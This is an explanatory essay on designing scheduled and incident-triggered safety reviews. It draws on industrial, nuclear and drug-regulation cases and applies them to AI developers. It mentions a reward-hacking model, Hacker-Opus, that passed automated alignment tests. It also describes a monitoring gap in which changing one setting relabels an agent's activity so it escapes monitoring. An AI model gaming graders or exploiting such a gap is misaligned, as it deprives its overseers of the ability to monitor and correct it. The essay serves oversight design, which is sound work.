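In 2001, the energy company Williams fitted new valves at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that makes ingredients for plastics. The plant had two reboilers, large heat exchangers in which hot water boils liquid propane for a distillation column. Originally, both ran continuously and were open to a pressure relief valve on top of the column. The new valves, part of a $270,000 project, let workers shut off one reboiler and clean it while the other kept running. They also made it possible to cut a reboiler off from the relief valve, so that pressure could not escape if liquid trapped inside became hot.

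The change should have triggered a review before anyone installed the valves. According to the CSB, Williams began the review on 2 March 2001, when the plant was already running with them. Managers from several departments answered on a checklist that the valves didn't need to be locked open and that the change didn't require a full hazard analysis. The team that carried out the five-yearly hazard analysis that year noticed that the valves were missing from the plant's drawings, but it considered only a minor upset if someone closed one by mistake.

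The team that did the next analysis, in 2006, paid particular attention to excess pressure. It found the danger and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. The scheduled analysis caught what the trigger had missed, as supporters of a combined design would hope, but it took five years.

Williams then failed to make the repair properly. In January 2010 its tracking system recorded the recommendation as complete, but workers had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use, so the spare was still cut off. Locking the valve open was itself a change that required a review, but Williams didn't hold one. A review might have exposed the mistake. The 2011 hazard analysis relied on the tracking system and listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard, without anyone checking the valves themselves.

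The plant had one more chance to catch the problem in May 2012, when an employee updating the drawings saw that the plant's list called for a lock only on the reboiler in use. The employee changed the drawing to match the list, and managers approved the work as complete. On 13 June 2013, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on the spare reboiler. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

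The CSB investigates plants after something has gone wrong, so this case can't show how many explosions the same rules prevented elsewhere. The waiting-time calculation treats the wait as over once a reviewer finds the problem, but at Geismar the danger lasted about seven years after that. A combined design therefore also needs a rule that somebody must check the repair before a finding is closed. For an AI developer, that could mean repeating the attack that defeated a safeguard once engineers report a fix. The next scheduled review should repeat the attack too, because a tracking system contains only what people have entered in it.

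Williams also had little to fear from the regulator. OSHA's fines after the explosion totaled $36,000, far less than the valve project had cost. The plant's 18-month closure must have cost much more, but the risk of a closure is a strong incentive only for managers who think an accident is likely.

### Nuclear plants and medicines

Most countries with nuclear power require a periodic safety review of each reactor about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards and examines the combined effect of ageing, modifications and experience elsewhere. Between reviews, it has to assess modifications before making them and report significant events. Reviewing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, such as when five small modifications each use up part of the same safety margin. The ten-yearly review can catch these combined effects as well as overlooked events.

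Japan had such reviews before the Fukushima Daiichi accident. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences assumed about six metres. TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the question further and took no interim precautions. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

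Both parts of the design had failed. Staff noticed new evidence, but the company didn't act on it in time, and the periodic reviews hadn't forced it to reconsider its assumption about the height of the wave. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident found that Japan's rules on periodic reviews and on re-evaluating hazards fell short of international practice. A review every ten years does little to correct an outdated assumption if the reviewers don't have to re-examine it. The case also supports requiring temporary safeguards while experts study a worrying result, because an accident may happen before they finish.

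Medicines regulators require less frequent safety reports as experience with a drug grows. In the EU, the maker of a new drug normally sends the authorities a report every six months for the drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Companies and regulators also look for new evidence that a drug may be causing a particular harm, called a signal, and assess it without waiting for the next report. The authorities can ask for an extra report at any time.

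Longer review intervals make sense for a drug because the drug stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. They would suit an AI model less well, because four years after its release people could be using it for work that nobody considered at the time. If legislators want the interval to vary, they should probably base it on how much the model and its uses are changing, and shorten it again after a major change.

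Benfluorex, sold in France as Mediator from 1976, shows how a dangerous drug can stay on sale despite both routine renewals and warning signs. The body converts it into the same active substance as fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that manufacturers withdrew in 1997 because it damaged heart valves. French doctors reported a case of valve disease in a Mediator patient in 1999, and the drug's licence came up for renewal every five years. But its maker, Servier, presented it as a treatment for people with diabetes or high blood fats, and regulators did not treat it as another fenfluramine. Sales ended only in 2009, after Irène Frachon, a hospital lung specialist, had collected cases and pressed the authorities to act. An official inquiry later concluded that the authorities could have withdrawn the drug in 1999.

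American drug regulators had related problems. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes the Food and Drug Administration's long-standing monitoring of approved drugs as weak, partly because it relied on doctors to suspect treatments they had chosen themselves. In 2006, after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine proposed that the agency review all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market. The office that approved the drug would share authority over the decision with a stronger safety office. People who approved a product are under some pressure to defend that decision, whether new evidence reaches them through a signal or a scheduled report.

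### When both parts have the same blind spot

Dates and triggers failed together in these cases because both relied on the same mistaken belief, and a second review adds little if it starts from the conclusion of the first. The mistake was in a tracking system entry at Geismar, the expected tsunami height at Fukushima, and the classification of a drug in France.

In the earlier waiting-time example, triggers missed 40% of changes and a scheduled review missed half. If the failures are unrelated, only 20% of changes get past both. If the reviewers miss every change the triggers missed, that figure rises to 40%. The company has then paid for a review that caught nothing new, though it can still truthfully tell a regulator that it has two layers of protection.

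AI developers are especially exposed to this problem because they use AI models to check other AI models. Charnock and colleagues note that models acting as graders can be fooled or systematically biased. They cite an Anthropic experiment with Hacker-Opus, a model with a strong tendency to seek rewards by illegitimate means. Anthropic's automated tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, did not detect severe problems, but the model was very willing to take part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. A company that used those tests both as a trigger and as the main evidence in its yearly report would have cleared the model twice.

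Assigning different people to the scheduled review helps only if they also look at evidence that the triggers don't rely on. If automated tests supply most of the triggers, the scheduled reviewers could interview engineers, read unfiltered logs and try to break the safeguards by hand. They could also start with the belief that would do the most damage if it were wrong, and assume that it is wrong. At OpenAI in early 2026, this would have meant asking what the models in unmonitored tests could do if they were better hackers than the company thought.

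Independent reviewers who know nothing about a system take longer to understand it and may waste time on problems that its designers solved years ago. A mixed team is probably the best compromise, with insiders explaining the system and outsiders choosing which explanations to test.

### What makes scheduled revision work

Government officials often defend old rules long after the evidence has changed. McCray and colleagues looked for cases of "planned adaptation", in which officials commit in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review. They found 32 American initiatives that were presented as revisiting existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, but only five met the definition.

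Six of the other programmes were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out the reviews. In others, officials changed rules without trying to learn how the old ones had worked. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies on the effects of its rules, but staff could not point to any rule that it had adjusted as a result.

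The five that qualified were the reviews of air quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of approved drugs, and two programmes on human and animal nutrition. In each, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The board keeps teams ready to leave for a crash site and studies near misses. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

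The board can't order anyone to adopt a recommendation. Its influence comes from its competence, from publicity and from not having to defend the original decision to certify the aircraft. In frontier AI, the developer typically investigates the incident, judges what it means and decides whether to change the safety framework. The outside investigators who went to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had some of the board's independence but needed the company's permission to be there.

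A known review date can also create demand for research. McCray and colleagues argue that nobody has much reason to investigate a question that officials regard as closed. Their best example is the EPA's reviews of particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in air. The agency has usually missed its five-year deadlines, but Congress paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. The reviews changed both the acceptable levels and which particles the agency measured. It moved from all suspended dust to particles below 10 micrometres across, and then to those below 2.5, because studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness.

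An AI developer's yearly review could have a similar effect if it ended with a list of missing evidence. For example, the company might write that it doesn't know whether its filter works in Swahili, name the person who will find out, and put the answer on next year's agenda. Without such a list, reviewers may discuss the same uncertainty every year.

Regular reviews also depend on dedicated funding. Experts used to review recommended nutrient intakes about every five years, but the programme lost its core funding in 1995. Since then, the organisers have had to find sponsors for each review, and the reviews no longer follow a regular cycle.

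McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary. They chose the five programmes because of their design and didn't test whether that design led to better rules. Separating the assessment of evidence from the decision might also be common among well-funded American programmes in general. Still, they found that planned adaptation always came from outside the agency. Agencies had good reasons to resist it, including tight budgets and the difficulty of enforcing a rule they might soon relax. AI developers have similar reasons, plus a commercial one, so legislators shouldn't expect a demanding combined design to emerge voluntarily.

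### Paying for both

A company with both dates and triggers will sometimes do the same work twice. It might spend October reassessing its cyber safeguards after an incident, then have to assess them again in January. Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs of an outside review don't depend on its scope. Managers have to negotiate the terms, and lawyers may have to oversee document disclosure. Several small reviews can therefore cost more than one large review with the same total scope, and the burden is heaviest for smaller companies.

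Letting the January review reuse October's work is the usual way to avoid repetition, but it can bring back the shared blind spot, because if October's team tested the wrong thing, January's reviewers will repeat the mistake. They can still avoid most of the repetition by reusing only the raw results and judging those for themselves. They should also rerun a few of the tests, chosen by someone who wasn't involved in October. This takes more work than copying the old conclusion but much less than starting again.

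Companies can also save on legal fees by negotiating a single agreement on access, confidentiality and security that covers both scheduled and triggered reviews. Outside reviewers could then start work sooner after an incident, when delay matters most.

### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues think any series of separate reviews leaves gaps in which a developer can release a model internally, give it new tools and change how it is monitored without outside review. They want independent evaluators to work inside the company continuously and to start a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change. They would accept periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-up only where continuous evaluation isn't yet feasible.

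With an employee's access, the evaluators could test the monitoring systems, question staff, attend meetings and read incident logs. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. If the company refused to give them further information, it would have to explain why. The evaluators would not have to wait for the company to announce that a trigger had occurred.

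In a pilot at Anthropic, METR's evaluator used such access to find gaps in the company's monitoring. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting would relabel an agent's activity so that it was no longer monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some work by subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

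These are impressive results for one person in three weeks, but they came from a single visit with a fixed end. The investigation at OpenAI was also temporary and took place after the attack. The pilots are good evidence for deep access but much weaker evidence for permanent access, because a visit of the same depth every three months might have found the same flaws.

The argument for resident evaluators is that they would already know the systems when something changed, and could check a month later whether a repair still worked. At Geismar, a resident evaluator might have gone to look at the spare reboiler. Charnock and colleagues concede that periodic reviews could offer comparable assurance where a company's systems change slowly, but they expect this to be uncommon.

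Resident inspectors are normal in some industries. In the United States, slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners are permanently stationed at the largest national banks. But inspectors who are always on site can still miss problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The workers found it during an event-driven inspection, which the regulator had demanded after cracks appeared at other reactors.

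Working at a company for a long time may even make evaluators more likely to share its assumptions. Those who eat lunch with the engineers every day can come to see the company's problems as the engineers do. Charnock and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. They also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Rotation, however, loses some of the familiarity that makes resident evaluators useful.

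Because evaluators may overhear trade secrets, the company also has to vet them, supply their laptops and supervise their access to sensitive systems. Their reports may also become evidence in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. As long as embedded assessment is voluntary, a developer that accepts it takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. A law requiring it of every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

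A shortage of evaluators is harder to solve by statute. If each of ten developers needed four full-time resident evaluators, the industry would have to find 40 people with rare skills and no serious conflict of interest. Many of them would come from the organisations that test models before release. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to draw more people into the profession over time, but until then every evaluator who moves into a developer's office leaves a vacancy elsewhere.

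Even the continuous model keeps dates and triggers, with quarterly public reports and separate investigations after serious incidents. The reports would let outsiders check whether the residents are still asking difficult questions, and the company would have to publish its response.
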